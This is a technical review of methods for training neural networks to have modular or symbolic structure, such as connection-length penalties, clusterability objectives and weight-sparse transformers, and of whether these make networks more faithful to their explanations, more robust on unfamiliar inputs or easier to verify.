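# Training neural networks to have modular or symbolic structure, and whether it makes them more reliable

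## What the methods change, and what counts as success

Training a neural network for structure means changing the training process so that the finished network organises its computation into parts a person can identify. These parts may be separate modules, named concepts, the branches of a sentence's grammar, the variables of a causal model or the steps of a program. Ordinary training scores only a network's outputs, not how it computes them. Researchers expect a network trained for structure to be easier to understand. Many also hope it will be more reliable, meaning that it will perform better on unfamiliar inputs, or that engineers will be able to prove things about it or safely remove parts of it.

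### Networks and how they learn

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by an adjustable number called a weight, then adds the results and another adjustable number called the bias. It passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The neuron's output on a given input is its activation. A network in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

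Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. The training loss measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the correct ones. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word fragment, or token, that actually came next. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight (the gradient), then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

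Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token of the text and revises that list layer by layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, describe the running list, or residual stream, as a shared channel. Each component reads from the stream and adds its output back to it:

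h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at any depth is the token's initial list of numbers plus everything earlier components have added. Attention heads mostly carry information between tokens. Each head scores how relevant other tokens are to the current one and copies over a weighted mix of their information. The MLP layers work on each token separately, and often transform the information already there or supply stored facts. But heads and MLP layers are parts of the architecture, and a job such as tracking whether a noun is plural need not be done by a single head or layer.

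Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret a network one neuron at a time. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. This is possible because a space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular, so each feature can have its own direction and interfere only slightly with the rest. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as unproven for large language models. They cite work in which neurons with mixed meanings arose even though the network had enough neurons for every feature, and they note that tools for extracting readable features from a network can do so even where there is no superposition. Several methods for imposing structure nonetheless target superposition.

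### Why the outputs do not settle the structure

Swapping two neurons in the same layer of a trained network, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change any of the network's outputs. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, point out that the swap doesn't change the task loss or the usual penalties on weight size either. They conjecture that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains, where a long connection uses more energy and space.

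An exchange of this kind only relabels neurons, but networks with the same behaviour can also differ in mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one item at a time, to report whether a string of binary digits held an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The team then looked for the smallest set of neurons that carried the answer in each network. They used interchange interventions, in which they ran a network on one input, replaced some activations with their values from another input, and checked whether the output followed the replacement. Ten networks needed two neurons, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Language models that differed only in random seed needed either two or three attention heads to pick out the right name in a sentence. These counts depend on the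 success rate that the researchers demand, so a difference of one may reflect a small shift across a threshold rather than a different algorithm. The same researchers also built by hand a pair of networks whose mechanisms clearly differ. One is recurrent and the other is a simple chain, but their outputs agree exactly at the moment of response, so no number of input–output trials at that moment could tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

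Even one fixed network can support several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny MLP, with two hidden layers of three neurons, on XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The network was small enough for them to test candidate explanations exhaustively. Many different circuits (subsets of units and connections credited with one behaviour) reproduced the network's outputs without error, and two different algorithms both passed interchange tests perfectly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports non-unique circuits, in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but concludes that they differ in structure while being interchangeable in function, so two circuits need not mean two mechanisms. Training for structure chooses among networks with the same task loss, but the chosen network may still have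 more than one explanation.

### Three ways to impose structure

The commonest method adds a term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × structure term

The structure term is a number that falls as the network gets closer to the organisation the researcher wants, and λ (lambda) sets how much that term counts relative to the task loss. At λ = 0, training is ordinary. At λ = 0.01, a change that lowers the structure term by 1 reduces the total loss if it adds less than 0.01 to the task loss. A λ that is too small has little effect, and one that is too large produces an organised network that does the task badly. Liu and colleagues, for example, give every neuron a position in space and add a penalty for each connection equal to its length times the absolute size of its weight. Performance dropped more on some tasks than on others. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%,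 while the error on one formula-fitting problem rose roughly tenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013. All of these networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor.

Researchers call such a term an auxiliary objective. Examples include penalties on connections between groups of neurons, the loss for sentence structure, training to match a causal model, logical rules used as a training signal, and much of the training for provable properties.

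A structural constraint is a rule that holds throughout training, whatever its effect on the task loss. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each gradient descent step. It gradually tightens this cap on nonzero weights until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A constraint suits this aim because the number of nonzero weights has no useful gradient. Changing a weight from 0.30 to 0.29, for example, leaves the count the same. The method has no λ, but choosing the cap involves the same trade-off, since tighter caps gave more readable but less capable models.

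Other constraints are built into the architecture. A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named concepts that a model's prediction must pass through. Transformers designed to be converted into programs use only operations that have an equivalent in code. Architectural constraints are often combined with an added loss. For example, a concept bottleneck usually needs one to teach each unit the concept it is named after.

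A gradient mask leaves both the loss and the permitted weights alone and changes which weights learn from which examples:

new weights = old weights − step size × (mask × gradient)

Methods that confine a capability to removable parameters use a mask, which is 1 for weights that may learn from the current example and 0 for the others. If only one block of neurons ever learns from texts about virology, then what the network learns from those texts should lie in that block, and engineers could later delete it. The mask governs only labelled examples, so experiments have to test whether the rest of the network picks up the same capability from unlabelled ones.

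The alternative to all three is to train the model as usual and explain it afterwards. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, call this approach post-hoc and training for structure intrinsic. They count a method as intrinsic if its interpretable parts are used in the model's computation, so that changing them changes the output. A post-hoc tool is often separate from the model, such as a small classifier that detects a concept in the activations, and it can misdescribe the model. But post-hoc tools work on existing models, whereas training for structure requires training or retraining the network. A network trained for structure also still has to be explained. The researchers who built the weight-sparse transformers ran a search to find the circuit for each task, then interpreted three of the circuits by hand, which took about a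 day of one person's work per circuit.

### Modular and symbolic

A module is a part of a network that does an identifiable job and interacts little with the rest. For these methods, a computation is symbolic when its internal states represent specified variables and its steps follow specified rules. A network that computes (a+b)×c, for example, can have one of these properties without the other.

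Suppose a network computes (a+b) × c. One group of neurons receives only a and b and passes a single number to a second group, which also receives c and gives the answer. This network is modular, but the number passed between the groups might be 7 − 2(a+b), or a nonlinear function of the sum that the second group undoes. To describe the network symbolically, a researcher must be able to say which activations represent a+b, how to decode them, and that the next step multiplies the decoded value by c. A network could also have a symbolic description without modules, if a decodable a+b were spread over all its neurons and each neuron also took part in the multiplication.

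An interchange intervention can test whether a network computes (a+b)×c by first adding a and b. The network runs on a=1, b=2, c=4, where the answer is 12, but the activations that supposedly hold a+b are replaced with their values from a run on a=3, b=4, c=5. If they hold the sum, the output should become 7×4 = 28. Another network might compute a×c and b×c in separate modules and add the results. It gives the same answers and is just as modular, but replacing one or both of its intermediate products gives 23, 24 or 35, not 28, because it never computes a+b.

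Liu and colleagues trained a network on the distance formula √((x₁−x₂)² + (x₃−x₄)²), and one layer ended up with a single active neuron whose activation correlated highly with the quantity under the root. This is good evidence of a bottleneck in the right place, but the correlation does not show that later layers use the neuron as that quantity. *NeurCAM* (2024) adopts a related distinction from Murdoch and colleagues between modular models, in which a user can interpret a meaningful portion independently, and simulable models, whose entire decision process a person can reasonably work through in their head.

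### Four tests of reliability

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the full network actually performs. The usual check is ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with zero or with its average. Researchers ablate a circuit to see whether the behaviour collapses, then ablate everything outside it to see whether the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues write the results as fractions of the full network's score M:

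necessity = 1 − M(circuit ablated) / M(full network)
sufficiency = M(everything else ablated) / M(full network)

They report that in practice a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Such claims can be tested strictly even in fairly large models. He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, with a fixed limit on the chance of error. However, certifying that one pair of attention heads is sufficient does not rule out that another pair is too.

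Out-of-distribution performance is accuracy on inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as longer sentences or familiar words in new combinations. Researchers can measure it without looking inside the network.

Structure is stable if it returns when researchers retrain from another seed and lasts when training continues. In one language model that He and colleagues followed, the smallest sufficient set of attention heads grew from two to three and shrank back to two over the second half of training, while accuracy did not change. An auditor's description of the model made midway would have been out of date by the end.

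The remaining test is whether the structure is useful for verification or control. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Control means that changing or removing a part of the network produces the intended change in behaviour and affects little else.

A method can pass one test of success and fail another. In a weight-sparse model, Gao and colleagues traced a readable circuit that computes how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. They inferred that a very long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail on long lists. The explanation was faithful, but the mechanism it described fails on unfamiliar inputs. A faithful explanation doesn't guarantee control either. Barez and colleagues warn that intervening on a correctly identified mechanism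 may not have the intended effect, partly because other components may compensate for the change. Control can also succeed without a full explanation. One direction in the residual stream may steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, even if it is only part of how the model represents refusal. A proof that a classifier's answer stays the same under a specified set of small changes to an image doesn't require the network to be readable, but it covers only those changes.

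### How a structure score can mislead

Training lowers the quantity that the structure term measures, but this can happen without making the computation easier to understand. For example, Liu and colleagues periodically swap two neurons in a layer when this shortens the connections. Each swap lowers the structure term and makes the network's diagram easier to read, but the network still performs exactly the same operations.

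Barez and colleagues describe a subtler case in sparse autoencoders, post-hoc tools that re-express a model's activations as a mix of a few entries from a large dictionary. A penalty on the total size of the mixing coefficients should drive most of them to zero. But training can instead shrink all the coefficients and enlarge the dictionary entries to compensate, which lowers the penalty without changing the output or reducing the number of entries in use. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of each entry. The same survey describes an attempt to make transformer neurons readable by using the softmax linear unit, an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete. More neurons had a single meaning as a result, but the suppressed neurons still carried many features at low strength, and a later normalisation step could scale those features back up.

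Modularity scores have a similar weakness. Clusterability, the share of a layer's squared weight that lies inside chosen groups of neurons rather than between them, measures the wiring but not what each group does. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports that a network can have moderately high modularity in its wiring and almost none in its function, and that specialisation was certain only when the connections between groups were very sparse. Papers that train networks directly for clusterability report conflicting results. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that multilayer perceptrons became more clusterable with little loss of accuracy, but *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing clusterability hurt accuracy and left the groups without meaningful roles.

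## Penalising connections between groups of neurons

Researchers can train a network to have separate parts by penalising the connections between them, so that training concentrates the weight inside each part. The idea grew out of attempts to find groups of neurons in networks that had not been trained to have them.

### Groups in ordinary networks

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper and colleagues treated a trained network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and the absolute size of each weight is the strength of the line between two points. An algorithm called spectral clustering then sorts the neurons into groups. It computes several eigenvectors of a matrix built from the connection strengths and uses them as coordinates, which puts strongly connected neurons close together, and it groups the neurons that lie near one another. The score for the result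 is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = sum over groups of (weight leaving the group ÷ total weight attached to its neurons)

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives, roughly, the share of a group's connection weight that leads out of it. A lower value means the groups are more separate.

Any uneven set of weights allows some division that looks better than chance. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. In one test they trained ten MLPs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and then removed 90% of the weights. When they divided each network into four groups, every one had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled copies. But the average n-cut was 1.84, against 2.04 for the shuffled copies, so about 46% of a group's connection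 weight led out of it instead of 51%. The difference is statistically clear, but a group is hard to study on its own when nearly half its connection weight leads to other groups.

The same team tested whether clusters reflect separate computations. They put two digits side by side in one image and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, a task in which different neurons could process each half. They trained other networks to name the digit in images that showed two examples of the same one. The networks trained on sums were more clusterable relative to their own shuffled versions, but their n-cuts were no lower than those of the other networks. This is modest evidence that a network's wiring reflects the computations it performs. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, used "modularity" and "clusterability" interchangeably for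 a low n-cut, while the 2021 paper kept the narrower term, "clusterability".

Filan and colleagues also tried to raise clusterability during training by adding three of the smallest eigenvalues of the clustering matrix to the loss. These eigenvalues are low when a graph splits easily into groups. On digit images shrunk to 7×7 pixels, the average n-cut fell from 10.0 to 8.9 while test accuracy stayed at about 96%. However, shuffled copies of the penalised networks averaged 8.1, so the penalty had changed the mix of large and small weights without arranging them into better groups. After pruning, the penalised networks had a lower n-cut than their shuffled copies (5.5 against 6.3), but their accuracy was 89.6%, against 93.4% for pruned networks trained without the penalty. Another method, which needs less computation, strengthened the starting weights within randomly chosen groups and then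 trained as usual. This raised clusterability in MLPs but had much less effect in convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image.

### Placing neurons in space

Brain-inspired modular training, the method in which Liu and colleagues penalise long connections, doesn't require anyone to choose groups. It spaces the neurons of each layer evenly along a line and stacks the lines one above another. The length of a connection is the sideways distance between its two neurons plus the gap between their layers. The loss is:

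total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of length × |weight| + sum of gap × |bias|)

In the experiments on formulas, the lines of neurons were 2 units wide and 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.5 to the neuron directly above therefore added 0.05 to the penalty, and the same weight to a neuron 1.2 units to the side added 0.65. If the width is zero, every connection has the same length and the method reduces to the standard L1 penalty on the absolute size of weights. On a test problem, the L1 penalty alone gave a fairly sparse network that was not modular.

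Gradient descent can't move a neuron, so it may be unable to shorten a long connection that the task needs. Every 200 steps, the method picks the neurons with the largest total incoming and outgoing weight. For each one, it looks for the neuron to swap positions with that would most reduce the penalty on its connections.

Networks trained on formulas with a known structure often developed that structure. In one task, the first output depended only on x₂ and x₄ and the second only on x₁ and x₃, and the network split into two unconnected halves. In another, the network had to compute x₁², x₁²+x₂² and x₁²+x₂²+x₃². One layer kept only three active neurons, which corresponded to x₁², x₂² and x₃².

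For an algorithmic task, Liu and colleagues trained an MLP to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The finished network had three branches that look separate in the diagram, but an engineer could not remove one and expect the rest to work. Removing one cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the branch. Each branch probably supplies partial evidence, and the network needs all three. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but if each branch could find the answer alone, the other two would usually still be right after one was removed.

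Another network learned to combine reorderings of four objects. Only nine numbers in its representation of each reordering stayed active, and one of them distinguished even from odd reorderings. Each reordering can also be written as a 3×3 matrix, which has nine entries, and the team first took this match as support for the theory that networks learn such matrices. They then tested whether the nine numbers were a linear function of the matrix entries. The best fit left 56% of the squared magnitude unexplained, so the representation was at least partly something else.

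The team also applied the penalty to a small transformer that had to infer a hidden slope from one example and use it on another input. The connections became sparse and the predictions stayed good, but no single neuron determined the slope, which pairs of neurons encoded nonlinearly. In an image classifier with neurons laid out in three dimensions, the penalty removed connections to border pixels that are always blank.

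Liu and colleagues measured modularity with Newman's method, which compares the connection weight inside groups with the amount expected if the same neurons were connected at random. Averaged over five seeds, their networks scored higher on every task than networks trained with no penalty or with an L1 penalty. Newman's score does not depend on neurons' positions, so swapping neurons cannot raise it by itself. This makes it a better check than the length penalty, though it still measures only how neurons are connected.

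Adding random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights also changed the connections in later layers considerably, although the modules mostly stayed in the same positions. Networks trained from different seeds differed in detail, and most had an odd number of branches. A researcher could expect the same general tree shape after retraining but would have to map each network again. All of these were toy problems, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the method works on larger ones.

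### Clusterability as a training target

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, dispense with the geometry and reward clusterability directly. They assign the input and output neurons of a layer to k groups and compute:

C = sum of w² over connections within a group ÷ sum of w² over all connections

Suppose a layer has two input neurons and two output neurons, with weights [[3, 1], [1, 3]], and each group contains one input and its corresponding output. The squared weights within groups add up to 9 + 9 = 18, and all four add up to 20, so C = 18/20 = 0.9. With k equal-sized groups and the squared weight spread evenly, C is 1/k, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.25 for four.

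Training maximises C:

total loss = task loss − λ × (sum of C over the chosen layers)

The paper subtracts the clusterability term in one formula and adds it in another, but the stated aim and the results make clear that training is meant to increase clusterability. λ is 40 in the text and 20 in a table of settings. Golechha and colleagues report that the results were stable across various values of λ.

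The slope of C shows how strongly the penalty acts on each weight. If S is the sum of all squared weights, a small increase in a within-group weight w changes C at the rate 2w(1−C)/S, and a small increase in a between-group weight w changes it at the rate −2wC/S. In the example, these rates are 0.03 for each weight of 3 and −0.09 for each weight of 1, so training pushes the between-group weights towards zero three times as strongly as it pushes the within-group weights up. Halving every weight leaves C at 0.9, so a network can't improve its score by shrinking all its weights, although it can under the penalty on length.

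But a network can improve its score without removing any connections between groups. Changing the weights to [[30, 1], [1, 30]] raises C to 0.999, although the two between-group weights stay the same. C also doesn't depend on activations, even though a weight of 0.1 applied to an activation of 50 contributes more to the receiving neuron than a weight of 3 applied to an activation of 1.

The groups stay fixed. Golechha and colleagues tried choosing them by spectral clustering, using either the weights or their gradients. The gradients gave a slightly better starting point, but the advantage disappeared during training, so they split each layer into usually four consecutive blocks of equal size. This choice does little harm in a network that starts from random weights, because its neurons have no roles yet. In a pretrained language model, the same blocks may divide existing structure.

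Without the penalty, networks had little separation of this kind. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, spectral clustering gave an ordinary network a C of about 0.6 for two groups, against a baseline of 0.5. The algorithm does not try every possible division, so a better one may exist. Pythia-70m, a small open language model, scored 0.60 for two groups and 0.24 for four, which is just below the four-group baseline. Two epochs (passes through the data) of further training with the penalty raised these scores to 0.98 and 0.97.

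### What the clustered networks gained

Golechha and colleagues made every component of a one-layer transformer completely clusterable, and the model could still do its task of adding numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113. On CIFAR-10, the clustered network had over 95% accuracy on every class. For GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, they trained the input and output matrices of each MLP until clusterability stopped rising or performance began to fall. They report the value at that point as the layer's maximum clusterability, so the maximum is defined as a level that does not reduce performance. They conclude that clustering did not reduce overall performance on the tasks studied, but they also report that Gemma, a larger language model from Google, did worse on chemistry questions when trained for modularity.

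The clearest gain was in circuit size. Golechha and colleagues used an automated search to repeatedly remove connections that did not contribute to recognising a class, then counted those that remained. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters than those in the clustered one, so the clustered circuits were about 38% smaller. MNIST gave similar results. Deleted weights alone cannot explain the reduction, because connections between groups make up so little of the network. The team counts 1,024 of them, or 0.37% of the network's 271,424 parameters. Dividing the 64-by-64 layer they describe into four groups would actually give 3,072, but that is still only 1.1%. The penalty on one layer apparently changed how the rest of the network handled each class. The team did not run the search on language models because it takes a lot of computation. Circuit size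 is also only a proxy for whether a person can understand the circuit.

To test whether each group had its own function, they ablated one group at a time, and then all the groups except one. On CIFAR-10, some groups were both necessary and sufficient for recognising a particular class, such as trucks. But arbitrary groups of neurons in a network trained without the penalty also specialised in classes, so the truck group is not evidence that the penalty worked. On the chemistry questions, the groups in Gemma hardly specialised by topic, with or without the penalty.

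The GPT-2 results are harder to use because the paper describes the same figure in two opposite ways. According to the main text, for most examples only one or two of the clustered model's groups could handle the example alone, while in the ordinary model three or four often could. According to an appendix, three of the clustered model's groups could often each handle an example alone, while many examples in the ordinary model needed several groups together. The first account would mean that clustering made the groups more specialised, and the second that it made them more interchangeable. In a separate test with only one group active in the fifth layer, the clustered GPT-2 got 80% of examples wrong and did much worse than the ordinary model. Some of these errors may come from the disruption itself, because switching off three quarters of a layer puts a network in a state that never occurred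 in training.

*Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) presented an earlier form of this penalty as a way to make networks easier to interpret. But the 2025 paper concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". *Sparse Competition during Training* supports this more cautious conclusion, as it found that groups made by enforcing clusterability had no meaningful roles.

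### From separate weights to separate functions

A network can have almost no weight between its groups and still lack specialised groups. One possible reason is that the groups duplicate each other, since the penalty does not reward them for doing different jobs. For example, four copies of the same small network, placed side by side, have a C of exactly 1 even though every copy does the same job.

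Another possibility is that information crosses between groups somewhere else, which C would not show because it describes one weight matrix at a time. In an image classifier, the output layer can combine all the groups at the last step. In a transformer, information can cross through the residual stream. Suppose the stream had only four numbers, and that group A reads and writes the first two while group B reads and writes the last two. An attention head in the next layer can read all four and write a mixture to the first two. The next MLP's group A then works with information from B, although C is still 1 for both MLPs. In their GPT-2 and Pythia experiments, Golechha and colleagues applied the penalty to the MLP matrices but not to attention. They note that modules spanning several layers would need matching groups from one matrix to the next. Even matching groups would not be enough unless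 the penalty also covered the other paths between modules.

The same problem weakens a theoretical argument for clustering. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer of n neurons grows exponentially with n. Golechha and colleagues argue that splitting the layer into k groups reduces this number from roughly e^n to the much smaller sum e^(n_1) + ... + e^(n_k), where n_i is the size of group i, so an interpreter has fewer possible features to search. This holds if every feature lies inside one group. But a later layer that receives all n activations can use a direction that spans several groups.

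Ordinary networks tend to solve modular addition by representing numbers as combinations of waves. The fully clustered transformer's number representations contained a very similar pattern of frequencies, which Golechha and colleagues took as a sign that it had learned the same algorithm. If so, the penalty rearranged the connections without changing the method of calculation. That could still help someone interpreting the network, because each search would cover fewer connections, but it would not give the groups new meanings. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules*, which compared wiring with function directly, likewise calls a notion of specialisation based on structural modularity "likely too simple" for situations of real-world complexity.

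Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, start from functions and look for the weights behind them. They freeze a trained network and learn a mask of zeros and ones over its weights for one subtask:

masked weight = original weight × mask value

A penalty favours zeros, so the mask should keep only the weights that the subtask needs. They then invert the mask, which removes exactly those weights. If the network has a separate module for the subtask, the inverted network should fail at it and still do well on the complementary subtask. They mask individual weights because, they argue, clustering whole neurons may not always support meaningful conclusions. One neuron can serve two functions through different connections. Liu and colleagues cite this study among others that found imperfect modularity in ordinary networks. Such masks could also show whether,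 in networks trained for clusterability, the weights for one subtask all fall within one group.

### Modularity and unfamiliar inputs

Both Liu and colleagues and Golechha and colleagues mostly tested their networks on data like the training data. Most of the evidence on whether modularity helps with unfamiliar inputs comes from networks with modules built into the architecture. These networks are a more favourable test of modularity than networks trained with a penalty, because their modules are separate from the start.

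Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, assessed common designs of this kind. According to *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (2022), they found that these designs suffer from collapse, in which the system relies mostly on a few modules, and from poor specialisation, in which modules do not line up with the parts of the task. They concluded that modular systems learned end to end are not optimal. A clusterability penalty also leaves gradient descent to determine what each group does, since it only keeps the groups apart. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* adds that even a module designed for one factor of the input, such as shape, can pick up spurious influence from others, such as colour, if the input mixes them together. The module would then carry the wrong association over to new combinations.

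In these comparisons, a modular system may do well simply because it used more computation. *I Have an Attention Bridge to Sell You* (2024) controlled for this by comparing ordinary transformers and modular systems on machine translation with the same computing budget. Some of the modular systems had a "bridge", a set of layers that researchers had expected to improve generalisation, but they never clearly outperformed those without one. An ordinary transformer usually did as well as the best modular system or better. The only modular design that beat it had a single encoder for all languages and a separate decoder for each. Results also depended heavily on which language pairs were available in training. The experiments were small, and the findings may not hold with more languages or larger models.

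A more favourable case comes from *THEIA* (2026), which concerns a modular network for a logic in which statements can be true, false or unknown. One set of experiments tests generalisation to longer chains of reasoning steps, changing only the network that computes each step and keeping the data, input encoders and training procedure the same. The modular network has about 1.5 million parameters and the unstructured MLP has 2.75 million, so *THEIA* treats any advantage on longer chains as a lower bound on what modularity contributes. That doesn't follow, because extra parameters can also help a network memorise patterns that fail on longer chains. Shared training settings can also distort the comparison. At a learning rate that suited the other networks, one transformer never exceeded the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, about 43%. A different transformer, with tuned settings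 and its normalisation steps placed earlier in each layer, maintained its performance on longer chains, although it had no built-in modules for the logic.

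## Language models with nearly all weights set to zero

A penalty on connections between groups requires someone to choose the groups, and it leaves the connections inside each group as dense as before. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead limited the number of connections in the whole model, and training determined where they went. A model that spreads a concept across many neurons needs many weights to write the concept and read it back. If each neuron has only a few connections, the model should store each concept in a few places, and a person should be able to follow the connections between them.

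### Training under a tightening cap

The models are small GPT-2-style transformers that predict the next token of Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, or channels. Two OpenAI models generated the training data. Part of it consists of simple, repetitive idioms, which the team hoped would make interesting circuits appear in smaller models.

In each training step, a standard variant of gradient descent updates every weight, including those that are zero. The method then reapplies the cap, keeping only the weights in each matrix with the largest absolute values. Suppose the cap allows two nonzero weights out of four, and an update leaves the four at 0.50, −0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The method keeps 0.50 and −0.03. If the next update takes the weights to 0.50, −0.01, 0.02 and 0, it keeps 0.50 and 0.02, replacing one connection with another. A zeroed weight has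 to exceed a kept one in absolute value within a single step, so replacements should become rare once the kept weights are large. Gao and colleagues believe that their procedure doesn't explore the possible sets of connections as well as it could. It also leaves many neurons dead, which wastes part of the training.

The cap on nonzero weights has no effect at first, then tightens steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. It covers biases and the initial representations of tokens as well as the weights between neurons. A milder cap keeps only the largest quarter of activations at several points in each layer. The only dense component is a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. Without it, the model would have to use its few nonzero weights to memorise common pairs of tokens.

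The team also tried replacing the cap on nonzero weights with a penalty based on a smooth estimate of their number. On a small language-modelling task, the penalty gave a slightly higher loss than the cap at every level of sparsity. A strong penalty often drove all the weights to zero, and the model then stopped learning. To prevent this, the team had to stop the penalty from rewarding further reductions once the number of nonzero weights fell to a set level.

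### Pruning the model to a circuit

In a model with few nonzero weights, the parts that produce different behaviours are still mixed together. To separate them, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one task, it chooses whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it chooses whether to follow a variable name with `.add` or `+=`, which depends on whether earlier code made the variable a set or a string.

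They describe the model as nodes joined by edges. A node is a single neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning procedure keeps the model's weights fixed and learns one extra number for each node. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, the procedure replaces the node's activation with its average over the training data. Training adjusts these numbers to lower:

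pruning loss = task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

The constant c sets the penalty for each node kept. An on–off switch has no useful slope, so the procedure replaces it with a smooth curve when computing gradients. It then keeps just enough nodes to reach a task loss of 0.15, the loss of a model that always gives the right token a probability of about 86%. The result depends heavily on settings such as c, and the team ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task to find good settings. Finally, they fitted a scale and a shift to the circuit's output scores, but said it was unclear whether this is justified in general.

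To compare circuit sizes fairly, the researchers pruned a sparse and a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss. These circuits were sufficient, since they performed the tasks with every other node held at its average value. They were also necessary, because ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

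The 16-fold figure counts edges, which favours sparse models. If two circuits contain the same number of nodes, the one from the dense model will have more edges because nearly every pair of nodes in adjacent layers has a nonzero weight between them. Fewer edges do help a reader who has to trace every connection, but the figure doesn't show that the sparse model needs 16 times fewer nodes for the same task.

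### How one model closes a string

The clearest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and determines how the model closes a string. In these models, an opening bracket and quote form a single token, such as the `("` in `print("hello")`. When the string ends, the model must output either `")` or `')`.

The circuit uses one attention head, which finds relevant tokens by matching the current token's query against their keys and copies over their values. The circuit works as follows:

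1. The first MLP layer computes two signals from each token. One neuron detects quotes and is positive for both `("` and `('`. Another classifies them and is positive for `("` but negative for `('`.
2. The attention head, in a later layer, uses the detector as its key. Its query is always positive, so it attends strongly to the opening quote and ignores the text in between.
3. The head uses the classifier as its value, so it copies a positive number to the last token if the string began with a double quote and a negative number if it began with a single one.
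4. A positive number raises the score of `")`, and a negative one raises the score of `')`.

Calling the query constant is a simplification. When the team fixed it at one value across all the training text, the model's loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. The query's variation therefore matters a little, though much less than its average level.

The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues hope that, with so few edges, someone could find such a circuit by reading the weights, without first choosing a task. On ordinary code, one node that carries the head's output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They picked this node because it was unusually clear, and report that some other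 nodes in the circuit respond to more than one thing.

### How another model counts brackets

The bracket-counting circuit decides whether a list should end with `]` or `]]`. An opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and a head in the third attention layer adds these into one "open bracket" signal. The head's queries are close to zero, so it attends to all tokens equally and computes an average:

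depth signal = number of opening brackets ÷ number of tokens so far

A head in a later layer uses this depth signal as its query. It attends to the list only if the signal is strong enough to outweigh a fixed alternative, called an attention sink. The head therefore promotes `]]` only when the signal exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket gives a signal of 0.1, and the model correctly chooses `]`. A nested list with two opening brackets gives 0.2, and the model correctly chooses `]]`. If the nested list runs to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, the signal falls to 0.05 and the model wrongly chooses `]`. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list raises the signal from 0.1 to 0.2, so the model should wrongly choose `]]`.

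Gao and colleagues produced both errors in the unpruned model. This is stronger evidence than the pruning scores, because they derived the predictions from the circuit and tested them on inputs that weren't used in pruning. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists, so the weakness isn't unique to sparse training. This doesn't show that dense models count by averaging, because they could fail on long lists for other reasons, and the team didn't trace their mechanism.

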